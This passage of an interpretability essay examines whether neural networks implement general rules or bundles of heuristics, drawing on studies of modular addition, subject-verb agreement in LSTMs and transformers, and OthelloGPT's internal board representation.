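McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that a number can be identified from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7, there are 13 candidates, starting with 3, 10 and 17. If it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A set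 of numbers that share a remainder, such as those 13 candidates, is called a coset.

A neuron can respond to an exact coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6 fall on the same point of the circle. With a prime modulus, every number has its own point, but a neuron still responds to the numbers whose points lie near its centre. The team calls such a cluster an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a neighbourhood on its own circle, and across several circles only the right answer lies in every neighbourhood.

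The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. The team estimates that a network with ln n randomly chosen frequencies has about a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other answer by more than 15% of the maximum score. For n = 113, ln n is 4.7, and the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies. The derivation relies on a rough approximation, but the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly logarithmically for moduli up to about 5,000. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception, since they learn every frequency.

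The unification depends partly on a broad definition of approximate cosets. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that any wave-shaped response satisfies the theorem. The theorem therefore adds little to the finding that the responses are wave-shaped. Their results for modulus 66 are better evidence, because networks of every architecture they tested tended to learn the frequencies that give exact cosets.

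Under this description, the network looks more like a bundle of heuristics. The 11 heuristics for addition modulo 7 also narrow down the answer until one candidate remains.

### Neuron, frequency component and whole network

Whether the network passes the tests for a causal common factor depends on which part of it researchers test. Specificity is hard to judge at any level, because these networks have no other task that a change could disturb. The other three questions have different answers at different levels:

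| Question | Single neuron | Frequency component | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No, it is inactive for about half the pairs | Yes, but weakly for some pairs in Pizza | Yes |
| Uniform effect | No | Yes for its own scores, according to the formulas | Yes, if all components change together |
| Sufficiency | No | In theory with a prime modulus, but not in practice | Yes |

The last column is uninformative because a lookup table would also cover every pair and be enough to produce the network's answers.

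The number of neurons a modular-addition network relies on depends partly on how it was trained. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with a standard method and with one that equalised the strength of the training signal to each first-layer neuron. By their measure, the number of neurons in effective use, out of 256, was 154 with the standard method and 254 with the other. They then removed neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the most damage. Accuracy fell below 50% after 23 removals in the standard network and 61 in the other.

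Their checks found the same circular method in both networks. The fitted waves explained only 57% and 42% of the variation in the logits, much less than in the network Nanda and colleagues analysed, but those waves alone gave the right answer for every unseen pair. The number of important neurons can therefore change greatly while the method stays the same.

Rotating one input's coordinates by half a step at every frequency, for example from 4 to 4½, would be a better test of uniform effect than changing the finished total, which would not distinguish a rule from a lookup table. The formulas predict that two neighbouring answers will then tie, whatever the other input is. A lookup table has entries for 4 and 5 but none for 4½, so there is no reason to expect it to produce this tie.

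### Whether summed votes can amount to one rule

The case for a general rule is that every frequency component contributes to every sum and follows the same formula, with no special cases for particular pairs. By Sasaki and colleagues' definition, a heuristic used alone gets at least one input wrong. A perfect Clock component used alone gets every input right when the modulus is prime. So does a perfect Pizza component when the modulus is an odd prime, because no two numbers are then exactly opposite and the factor never reaches zero. By contrast, the "total is 9 or 10" heuristic leaves 2 and 3 tied even when it works perfectly.

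Real components are less reliable than perfect ones, because at a single frequency the best wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. Rangamani's recurrent network got few answers right when only one frequency was left. If the modulus is composite, even a perfect component can be limited. With modulus 66, a component of frequency 11 can give only the answer's remainder after division by 6, so it counts as a heuristic by Sasaki's definition even though it takes part in every sum.

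A frequency component is unified by more than our decision to group its neurons together. The seven heuristics that respond to the size of the total also take part in all 49 sums if we treat them as one component, but only one of them is active for any given pair, so the group is a list of separate causes. In a frequency component, many neurons contribute to each answer, each neuron contributes to about half of all pairs, and their outputs combine into two coordinates that determine all of that frequency's scores. One formula also predicts each neuron's response from its centre, and such formulas could replace most of the neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network.

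The network has five common factors rather than one, and networks of this kind can often lose one without getting more answers wrong. This is the case against a general rule. It is not a serious problem under Davies's definition, which requires a causal common factor for all the transitions but does not limit the number to one. Each of the five components covers the whole table, unlike two mechanisms that divide it between them, such as one for totals below 7 and one for the rest.

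Pizza raises a more serious difficulty because different input pairs depend mainly on different components, as they do in a bundle of heuristics. In the example modulo 7, frequency 1 supplies about half of the right answer's score when the inputs differ by 1, but only an eighth when they differ by 3. Even so, every component favours the right answer for every pair, by an amount that follows the same formula. Pizza networks are causally systematic relative to addition, but less fully than networks whose logits follow the Clock formula.

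The modular-addition network therefore meets Davies's standard at the level of frequency components. It would fail if researchers examined only its neurons, because each one responds to a limited range of inputs and favours a few outputs, as a heuristic does. To show that a set of narrow neurons in a larger model is a bundle of heuristics, researchers also have to rule out that the neurons follow a common formula and together compute a quantity that covers the whole domain.

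## Subject-verb agreement: what fails when single units are removed

Language models learn grammar only as a by-product of predicting text. The grammatical rule researchers have studied most closely is that a verb agrees in number with its subject, as it does in English and many other languages.

### A rule and two rules of thumb

In "The boys near the car know", the verb is plural because "boys" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "car", is singular. An intervening noun like "car" is called an attractor, because people sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake. To test a language model, researchers give it the sentence up to the verb and check whether "know" is more probable than "knows", a test that random guessing would pass half the time.

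In many sentences, a model could get the same answer as the grammatical rule with a cruder method, such as matching the verb's number to that of the nearest noun or the first noun.

| Sentence up to the verb | Correct form | Form that fits the nearest noun | Form that fits the first noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys | know | know | know |
| The boys near the car | know | knows | know |
| The boys say that the farmer near the cars | knows | know | know |
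| The boys that the farmer near the cars | knows | know | know |

The attractor in the second row rules out the heuristic of agreeing with the nearest noun, but not that of agreeing with the first noun. Only the last two rows distinguish the grammatical rule from both heuristics.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, introduced agreement as a test for LSTMs. The networks learned a good deal of grammatical structure when the training targeted grammar directly, but made far more errors when trained only to predict text. The team concluded that predicting text was not enough for the networks to learn this structure.

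Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, got better results from LSTMs trained only to predict text in Italian, English, Hebrew or Russian. The networks were reliable even on nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously", and in Italian they did nearly as well as people. Nonsense sentences keep the networks from relying on meaning or familiar word pairs, but a network could still get this example right by matching the verb to the first noun.

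### Removing 1,300 units one at a time

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied the English network that Gulordava's team had trained on Wikipedia. They set each of its 1,300 units (two layers of 650) to zero in turn and measured its accuracy on simple generated sentences, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

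Two units stood out, both in the second layer. Removing unit 776 caused errors only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 caused errors only when it was singular. A dash in the table means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence up to the verb | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100% | – | – |
| The boys | 100% | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately | 98.7% | – | 82.0% |
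| The boys openly and deliberately | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |

When the attractor differed in number from the subject, removing one unit out of 1,300 reduced the network's accuracy to roughly chance. No other single unit had this effect consistently. On natural sentences from the test set by Linzen and colleagues, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. Removing unit 988, the singular unit, made little difference on those sentences, and its role was visible only in sentences constructed to test for it.

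### How the gates store and release a number

Each LSTM unit has a cell, which holds a value from one word to the next, and three gates with values between 0 and 1. At every word, the unit updates its cell and then produces an output:

- new cell value = forget gate × old cell value + input gate × candidate value
- output = output gate × tanh(new cell value)

The candidate is the value that the current word would write to the cell, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For the singular unit and the sentence "The boy near the cars greets the guy", an idealised version works as follows:

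1. **Store.** At "boy", the forget gate is 0, the input gate is 1 and the candidate is −1, which stands for singular. The cell value becomes 0 × (old value) + 1 × (−1) = −1.
2. **Hold.** From "near" to "cars", the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0. Even if "cars" produces a candidate of 0.8, the cell value stays at 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0.8 = −1.
3. **Release.** Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the unit outputs tanh(−1), or about −0.76. Its weights to singular verb forms are negative, so this output raises their scores. Its weights to plural forms are positive, so their scores fall.

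For a plural subject, the singular unit's input gate should stay shut while the plural unit does the equivalent job. The real units behaved much like this, except that the input gate did not close completely on the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest this may help with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number, as in "the car keys".

Something has to control the gates, so the team looked for units whose activity reflected sentence structure. They trained a simple model to predict from the units' activity how many phrases were still unfinished at each word. The model explained 85% of the variation in that number, and a small group of units had unusually large weights in it. On most of the tasks with an attractor, removing the whole group lowered accuracy more than removing random groups of the same size did.

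One member of the group, unit 1150, stayed active from the subject to its verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between, and its activation dropped abruptly afterwards. It also had exceptionally strong connections to both number units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates, so while active it pushes the number units toward keeping their stored value and blocking input from new nouns.

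The evidence for the number units is stronger than ablation alone could provide. Davies's grid showed that a component can be necessary without carrying any information, but these units take different values for singular and plural subjects, and their output weights separate singular from plural verbs. The evidence for unit 1150 comes from its activity and connections, since removing it alone had no comparable effect. One test would be to switch this unit off at "near" in "The boys near the car". If the interpretation is right, "car" should overwrite the stored number and the network should favour a singular verb.

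### A separate mechanism for short distances

Removing either number unit did not noticeably harm agreement when the verb directly followed the subject, so the network must also represent number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the subject's number from all the other units. The probe worked for several words after the subject, but its readings reversed at an attractor (an intervening noun of the opposite number), so the other units were tracking the most recent noun.

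The team identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Removing them hurt the network's performance on the easy sentences more than removing ten random units did. Even when the network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units almost always encoded the correct grammatical number. The team suspects that the short-range units had outweighed them.

The short-range mechanism is a heuristic in the sense used earlier, because on its own it gives the wrong verb form whenever the nearest noun differs in number from the subject. The network scores verb forms using both this heuristic and a stored value that tracks the subject's number.

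### One stored number at a time

A mechanism with so few units should have trouble when a sentence requires it to remember the grammatical number of two subjects at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested this prediction on Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020).

They first checked that the mechanism appeared in more than one network, using the Italian LSTM from Gulordava's team and 19 more with different starting weights. For plural subjects followed by a singular attractor, removing two units reduced average accuracy to chance, and every network reached chance with fewer than four removed. In 19 of the 20, the most important unit stored the number when the subject appeared and held it until the verb. Seven of these units represented both numbers, for example with a negative value for singular and a positive one for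 plural. The others mainly marked the plural, and the networks defaulted to the singular. The team found similar units for grammatical gender.

The main experiment compared sentences like those in the last two rows of the first table. In "The boys say that the farmer near the cars knows", the verb that agrees with "boys" comes before "farmer", so the number unit can reset and store a new value at "farmer". The Italian network made almost no errors on sentences of this type. Agreeing with the first noun or the nearest noun can't explain that result, so it is some of the best evidence that the mechanism follows sentence structure.

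Replacing "say that" with "that" gives "The boys that the farmer near the cars knows", where a later verb must agree with "boys". The unit kept the number of "boys" until that main verb, even when another subject and verb intervened. But when the two subjects differed in number, the network did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually making it agree with the main subject. When the inner verb directly followed its subject, as in "The boys that the farmer knows", the short-range units could supply the number, and the network did better than chance.

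The team gave the same types of sentence to 61 Italian speakers, who read them one word at a time and reported any violations. Like the network, people missed more errors on the inner verb than on the main verb, although the main verb is farther from its subject. Unlike the network, they stayed marginally above chance on the inner verb when it was separated from its subject. Lengthening the inner clause did not hurt them significantly more. People may have a similar limit that is one dependency higher, but the experiment did not test deeper nesting.

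In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in English with four sizes of GPT-2 and the LSTM. The transformers made almost no errors on the inner verb when it directly followed its subject. When three words, such as "near the cabinets", separated the two, all of the transformers fell below chance if the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. The LSTM also fell below chance in the reverse case, with a plural subject between two singular nouns.

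In both cases, agreeing with either the first noun or the nearest noun gives the same wrong verb form. The LSTM's mechanism explains why these cases are the hardest. Its long-range units hold the number of the first noun and its short-range units hold that of the last, but nothing reliably holds the number of the noun in between. This explanation does not apply directly to GPT-2, because a transformer keeps separate activations for every word. Information about the inner subject should still be available, so the attention heads may be drawing on the wrong word.

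GPT-2 is an old model, and its errors are weak evidence about current ones. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) found that six newer models answered questions about nested sentences less accurately as the nesting deepened, especially when the events described were implausible. But those questions tested comprehension, and a model could get wrong who did what to whom while still making every verb agree.

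### Agreement in transformers

A transformer needs to recognise the subject's number, move that information to the word before the verb, and raise the scores of the matching verb forms. When the subject comes immediately before the verb, the information doesn't need to be moved.

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) patched individual neurons in Transformer-XL, XLNet and several sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, and measured how far the preference between the two verb forms shifted. In GPT-2, the effects kept growing towards the last layers when the verb directly followed the subject, but peaked in the upper-middle layers and then dropped to zero when even one adverb came in between. Transformer-XL showed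 the same two patterns, and XLNet showed only the second. The team concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two distinct agreement mechanisms.

Part of this contrast may come from the design of transformers. A neuron in the last layer can affect only the prediction made at its own token. If the altered neurons were those at the subject's token, their effect in the last layer had to be zero whenever another word came between the subject and the verb, whether or not the model used the same neurons to choose the verb. Comparing individual neurons avoids this problem. Finlayson and colleagues took the 5% of neurons with the largest effects in each layer and found that different sentence structures shared some but not all of them, with more overlap between more similar structures. XLNet had less overlap than the other models, despite its single pattern across layers.

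Later studies found a more compact mechanism. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, patched components of Google's language model Gemma 2B on sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb. One attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect. At the last word before the verb, it added a signal along a single direction, with singular and plural subjects at opposite ends. One neuron in the same layer's MLP then raised the scores of plural verbs when its activation was positive and of singular verbs when it was negative.

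The pair then found the number direction using English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, which made the model favour plural verbs. Subtracting it from the output on sentences with plural subjects made the model favour singular verbs. The other leading predictions stayed mostly the same, so the change was fairly specific to number. In Gemma 2 2B, a similar head carried the number signal, but the intervention fully reversed the verb preference only when the subject was plural.

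Other researchers have traced agreement through sparse features, which are activation patterns that a separate network extracts so that only a few are active at a time. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) cites Marks and colleagues, who found agreement circuits with fewer than 250 components in two models, and Arora and colleagues, who showed that circuits of ordinary neurons can be just as small.

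Yao and colleagues found an even smaller circuit in Pythia-1b, an open model with a billion weights. It has ten neurons at the subject, one attention head that carries the subject's number to the word before the verb, and eight neurons there that adjust the verb's form. These neurons make up about one in 6,000 of those in the layers they searched. The neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and respond to singular nouns much as they do to words that are not nouns, so singular again seems to be the default.

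The team measured the circuit in two ways. For necessity, they ablated it and recorded how much of the preference for the right verb disappeared. For sufficiency, they patched it from the same sentence with the other subject number, and compared the shift with the effect of changing the subject itself. They had found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, but it also worked on others:

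| Material between subject and verb | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject's own action | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with another subject | 76% | 80% |
| None | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

A single direction in the head's output accounted for about 71% on both measures, compared with 67% and 68% for the whole head. A learned direction can exaggerate an effect, but this one exceeded the whole head only slightly. The circuit failed when the team appended an adverb to the sentences. It also omits a weaker second head and some neurons at the preposition, and the team selected its parts partly by hand.

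Pythia-1b's mechanism for agreement changed during training. The model had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when two heads in layer 15 carried most of the number signal. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become the most important. The number of neurons needed at the subject also fell overall. Accuracy stayed high, at 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end, so a behavioural test would not have revealed these changes.

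### Shared parts across languages and kinds of agreement

The Spanish result suggests that a model can use one mechanism for agreement in several languages. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared the important attention heads in 29 languages, using models from five families. Languages whose verbs change with the subject relied on similar heads. English, whose present-tense verbs change only in forms such as "she knows", was more similar to those languages when the sentence required such a form. When two languages shared an important head, it usually drew on the same kinds of word in both.

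The prompts gave a verb, an instruction to put it in the present tense, and a pronoun, so they contained no attractor. The results show that models reuse the components that connect a pronoun to a verb ending, but not that these components can identify the subject in an ordinary sentence.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested seven models on 67 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. Removing those units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units, although the average ranged from 0.8 to 20.9 across models. Different patterns of subject-verb agreement shared about 40% of their selected units. Subject-verb agreement also shared units with other kinds of agreement,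 such as "these books". In a comparison of 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. The method may select units that respond to a mistake after it occurs, which are not necessarily the units that determine the verb form.

### Whether two mechanisms can implement one rule

The four test questions give different results for the LSTM and the transformers:

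| Question | Long-range units in the English LSTM | Number signal in Gemma 2B and Pythia-1b |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Agreement across intervening words, for one subject at a time | Several sentence structures, but not those with an added adverb in Pythia-1b |
| Uniform effect | Untested, since the experiments removed the units without reversing their values | Yes, reversing the signal usually reverses the preferred verb |
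| Specificity | Tested only on agreement | Good in Gemma 2B, where other leading predictions barely changed |
| Sufficiency | Untested, since the short-range units remained in place | Substantial, at about 80% for the Pythia-1b circuit |

The LSTM's separate units for singular and plural are only weak evidence against a general rule, because both follow the same steps and unit 1150 appears to control both. In Davies's terms, the number units resemble axioms for individual words, while unit 1150 resembles the twenty-first axiom, which specifies how words combine. Some of the Italian networks also used one unit for both singular and plural, so the method does not require separate units.

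The division between short and long distances matters more, because the grammatical rule applies at any distance. If one mechanism handled only adjacent verbs and another only distant ones, the network would have no causal common factor for agreement as a whole. But the LSTM's division is less strict, because it reads from left to right and its state after "The boys" is the same whether the next word is "know" or "near". The plural unit must therefore store the number in both cases, and removing it may do no harm in the short sentence only because the short-range units act as a backup. The long-range units could not fully replace the short-range ones, however, since removing the short-range units lowered accuracy on easy sentences.

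A heuristic that runs alongside a rule does not show that the rule is absent, just as memorised sums did not show that Doshi and colleagues' networks could not add. It does mean that the rule alone does not produce the network's behaviour. The nested sentences are stronger evidence against full generality, since no mechanism in the LSTM reliably handles them. A person doing long addition with room to write only one digit would also fail on some sums, and we might still say that they were following the rule. But Davies's standard requires the common factor to cover all the cases, and here it covers only sentences that require one long-distance number at a time. Within that limit, the LSTM has something close to a general rule, because the stored number matches the subject even when both simpler heuristics would give a different number.

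There is stronger evidence that the transformer circuits have a uniform effect, but weaker evidence that they follow the subject. Yao and colleagues used sentence templates in which the subject was always the first noun, and found the ten number neurons by examining that position. Their circuit explains how Pythia-1b carries a number to the verb, but not how the model selects "boys" as the source instead of "car". Gemma 2B and Pythia-1b therefore have a causal common factor for number across many sentences. Whether they have one for agreement with the subject depends on how the attention heads choose the source, which could be tested on sentences where the first noun and the noun nearest the verb both differ in number from the subject.

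## Othello: an internal board and the neurons that compute it

In the board game Othello, whether a move is legal can depend on many of the 64 squares, while subject-verb agreement depends on one property of one word. A single Othello move can also change several squares. A network that predicts legal moves from a list of earlier moves has to compute the board position and then determine which moves are legal in it. It could use a general rule for one step and a bundle of heuristics for the other.

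In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with two discs of each colour on the central squares. A player must place each disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of one or more opposing discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs. All opposing discs in such lines then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

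Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of moves, such as C5, C6. Nothing in the input showed that there was a board, that C5 is next to C6, or that discs change colour. Because the moves were random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

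The trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on test sequences it had never seen. Memorised games therefore can't explain the result, though a good enough bundle of heuristics could.

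### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues tested whether the model keeps track of the position by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the model's best layer. Because a probe with a hidden layer can do some of the computing itself, they also tested one on an untrained network, where it got at least 25% wrong. Training had therefore added information about the board, but apparently not in a form that a weighted sum of activations could recover.

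The difficulty came from the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. The probes' accuracy rose from 90.9% in the first layer to 99.6% in the seventh.

A simplified example shows why the labels matter. Suppose one activation is +1 when a disc is mine and −1 when it is yours, and another is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when the two numbers have the same sign, so their product gives the colour, but no weighted sum does. With colour labels, the linear probes levelled off at 75%, close to the 74% or so that a probe would score if it recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc.

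*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that linear probes with the new labels can recover the board even from a one-layer version of the model. Recovering the board with a probe is therefore not evidence that a network replays the game move by move.

Other networks learn the task too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. They also found that a linear map could closely align one model's internal features with another's. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than probes provide, partly because probes can pick up spurious correlations. However, models that had learned similar heuristics might also have similar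 features, and alignment does not show that a model uses those features.

Two other results from these experiments suggest that the models did not simply learn the rules. After training on 2 million games, they still made illegal moves 7.6% to 16.6% of the time, a high rate for a rule that fits in one sentence. When the models had to generate two moves in a row, the error rate was 2.8% to 6.2% even with the full training set. Two separate predictions, each with an error rate below 0.1%, should fail less than 0.2% of the time, so the test's format may have caused much of the difficulty.

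### Changing one square

Researchers have tested whether OthelloGPT uses its internal board by changing one square in the activations and checking whether the predicted moves fit the new position. The start of a game shows what should happen. Letters stand for rows, counted from the top, and numbers for columns. Black begins with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, which turns the disc on D5 black. If researchers then change D5 back to white in the model's activations, White's legal moves should change as follows:

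| Board | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| After Black's opening move | C4, C6, E6 |
| The same board with D5 changed to white | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

Changing the state of D5 should remove C6 from the predicted legal moves, add three new ones and leave C4 and E6 unchanged. If the network stored D5's state separately for each move that depends on it, editing one copy would change only some of these predictions.

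Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe decoded the new board, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on that board. They counted every missing legal move and every illegal move as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the unedited predictions had an average of 2.68 errors relative to the new board, and the edited ones had 0.12. They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, so the model could not have memorised the legal moves for them. On these boards, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

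With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could use a much simpler edit. Adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the direction for "empty", which removed a disc from the internal board, reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

The edits were also specific. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's top move fell. The squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal.

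Editing a single layer was not enough, however. In one example, the next layer restored the square's original state, and repeating the edit in five layers worked best. The network may recompute the board from the list of moves, or it may store backup copies. The experiments therefore show that a square's stored state controls the predictions when researchers hold it fixed across layers, which is slightly weaker than showing that a single copy normally controls them.

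Even so, the state of D5 is a good example of a causal common factor. Changing it alters every move that depends on it, in the way the rules require, and leaves the other moves unchanged.

### 192 facts or 67 parts

Each of the 64 squares can be in three states, which makes 192 possible facts such as "D5 is mine". Evans's language of names and predicates had the same structure. OthelloGPT could store these as 192 unrelated facts or combine 64 representations of squares with three representations of states.

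Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, designed a probe that can only use the second arrangement. It learns a list of numbers **r** for each square and a list **f** for each state. For any position, it also converts the model's activations into a table of numbers **B**, and it scores each combination of a square and a state as

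score = **r**ᵀ**Bf**

The probe assigns each square the state with the highest score. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, it was 99% accurate and needed 57.5% as many parameters as 192 separate directions. When the team compressed the separate directions to the same size by a standard method, accuracy fell to 85%, so the model's board has structure beyond general compressibility. Some of that structure matches the geometry of the board. About 60% of the squares whose 52 numbers were most similar to a given square's were its neighbours.

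This factoring would be trivial if each square had 64 numbers, because the probe could then give every square a separate slot and reproduce any set of 192 directions. With 52 numbers, it is a real but fairly mild constraint. Edits based on the factored probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once, but so did edits based on the separate directions.

Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model stores the board in this form. Davies's test of revision suggests how to find out. If the model has a single representation of "mine" for all squares, changing it should alter every square that contains one of the player's discs. In its edits, the team used a shared list for "mine" but applied it only to chosen squares.

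### A shared state and a shared rule

The edits show that OthelloGPT has a shared state for each square, meaning one stored value that affects many outputs. A shared rule would be one mechanism that carries out the same step in every case, such as checking for a line of opposing discs. A system can have shared state without a shared rule. In a spreadsheet, for example, a hundred formulas can refer to the same cell, so changing that cell updates all hundred results, even if someone typed each formula separately and made mistakes in a few.

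Beckmann and Queloz similarly distinguish two kinds of understanding in language models. A model has "state-of-the-world" understanding when it represents particular facts and tracks changes in them. It has "principled" understanding when a compact circuit connects those facts, so it no longer has to rely on memorising them.

Experiments with variants of Othello show that one internal board can serve more than one set of rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers with the same design as OthelloGPT on mixtures of ordinary Othello and invented games. In one variant, a capture changes only the two outermost discs in a line. In another, captured discs disappear, and players can move next to any of their own discs. The team trained a separate probe for each game in a mixture. When they edited the internal board in one game, the other game's probe worked nearly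 as well as the game's own.

A further variant kept the rules of Othello but scrambled the tokens that name the squares. The probe directions for the two games had an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. Rotating one set of directions raised the similarity to 0.98, while the same procedure raised it to only 0.68 for random directions. The two internal boards therefore had almost the same structure.

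Many move sequences are legal both in ordinary Othello and in the variant with limited captures, but lead to different boards in the two games. For these sequences, which game's rules the network followed depended heavily on a small circuit consisting of an MLP in the middle of the network and, in the next layer, one attention head and the MLP. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game, 48% went to moves legal in ordinary Othello when there was no intervention. Chawla and colleagues could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1% by pushing the circuit's activations one way or the other.

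This circuit contains another shared state, which records which game is being played. It affects many squares, but the experiment doesn't show how the model computes captures in either game. The intervention would have an effect whether the model used one capturing mechanism with a switch or two large collections of separate detectors, one for each game.

### From the board to the legal moves

More direct evidence about the rule comes from the neurons that turn the board into predictions. A move is legal if at least one straight line runs from the empty square through one or more opposing discs to one of the player's own. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of such lines as 1,036, counting every straight run of at least three squares in both directions. Of these, 76 start on the four central squares, which are never empty, so only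 960 can make a move legal.

Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each respond to a small group of these patterns, all of which make the same move legal. On 60,000 boards, the neurons scored above 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. In the three layers where the team measured coverage, neurons of this kind accounted for 75.2% of all the patterns. Including neurons that scored above 0.9 and neurons that corresponded to more than one move raised this to 90.6%.

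The neurons also affect the predictions. In the middle and later layers, removing one lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5%, but changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03%. In the last layer, removing a neuron instead raised the probability of its move by an average of 15%. Lin and colleagues suggest that neurons in the last layer lower the probability of strongly favoured moves so that all legal moves have similar probabilities.

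*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for such neurons. It fitted a decision tree to each neuron, which predicts the neuron's activation from a sequence of at most four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain square is empty. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%.

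The team then replaced neurons that met this standard with the outputs of their trees, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Replacing the same neurons with their average activations sharply reduced its accuracy. The short rules therefore preserve most of what the rest of the network uses from these neurons.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square, either of which would make a move there legal. They removed the neurons that responded to one pattern, then compared positions that contained only that pattern with positions that contained only the other. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block:

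| Effect on the legal move | Positions with the targeted pattern | Positions with the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability, in percentage points | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Cases where the probability fell below a tenth of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases where it fell below a hundredth | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The network thus uses partly different neurons to compute whether a move is legal along a diagonal and whether the same move is legal along a row, as it would if it used separate formulas. But in about two thirds of the targeted cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms contribute. The difference between the two conditions was also smaller for the 12 squares around the centre, which appear to share more of their neurons.

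Unlike most of the heuristics described earlier, these detectors respond to a pattern that makes a move legal whatever else is on the board, so a perfect detector would never favour an illegal move. On its own, it would still miss moves that are legal along other lines, so it counts as a heuristic under Sasaki and colleagues' definition. But 960 perfect detectors, each covering one case of the general rule, would together give exactly the same answers as the rule.

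### From the moves to the board

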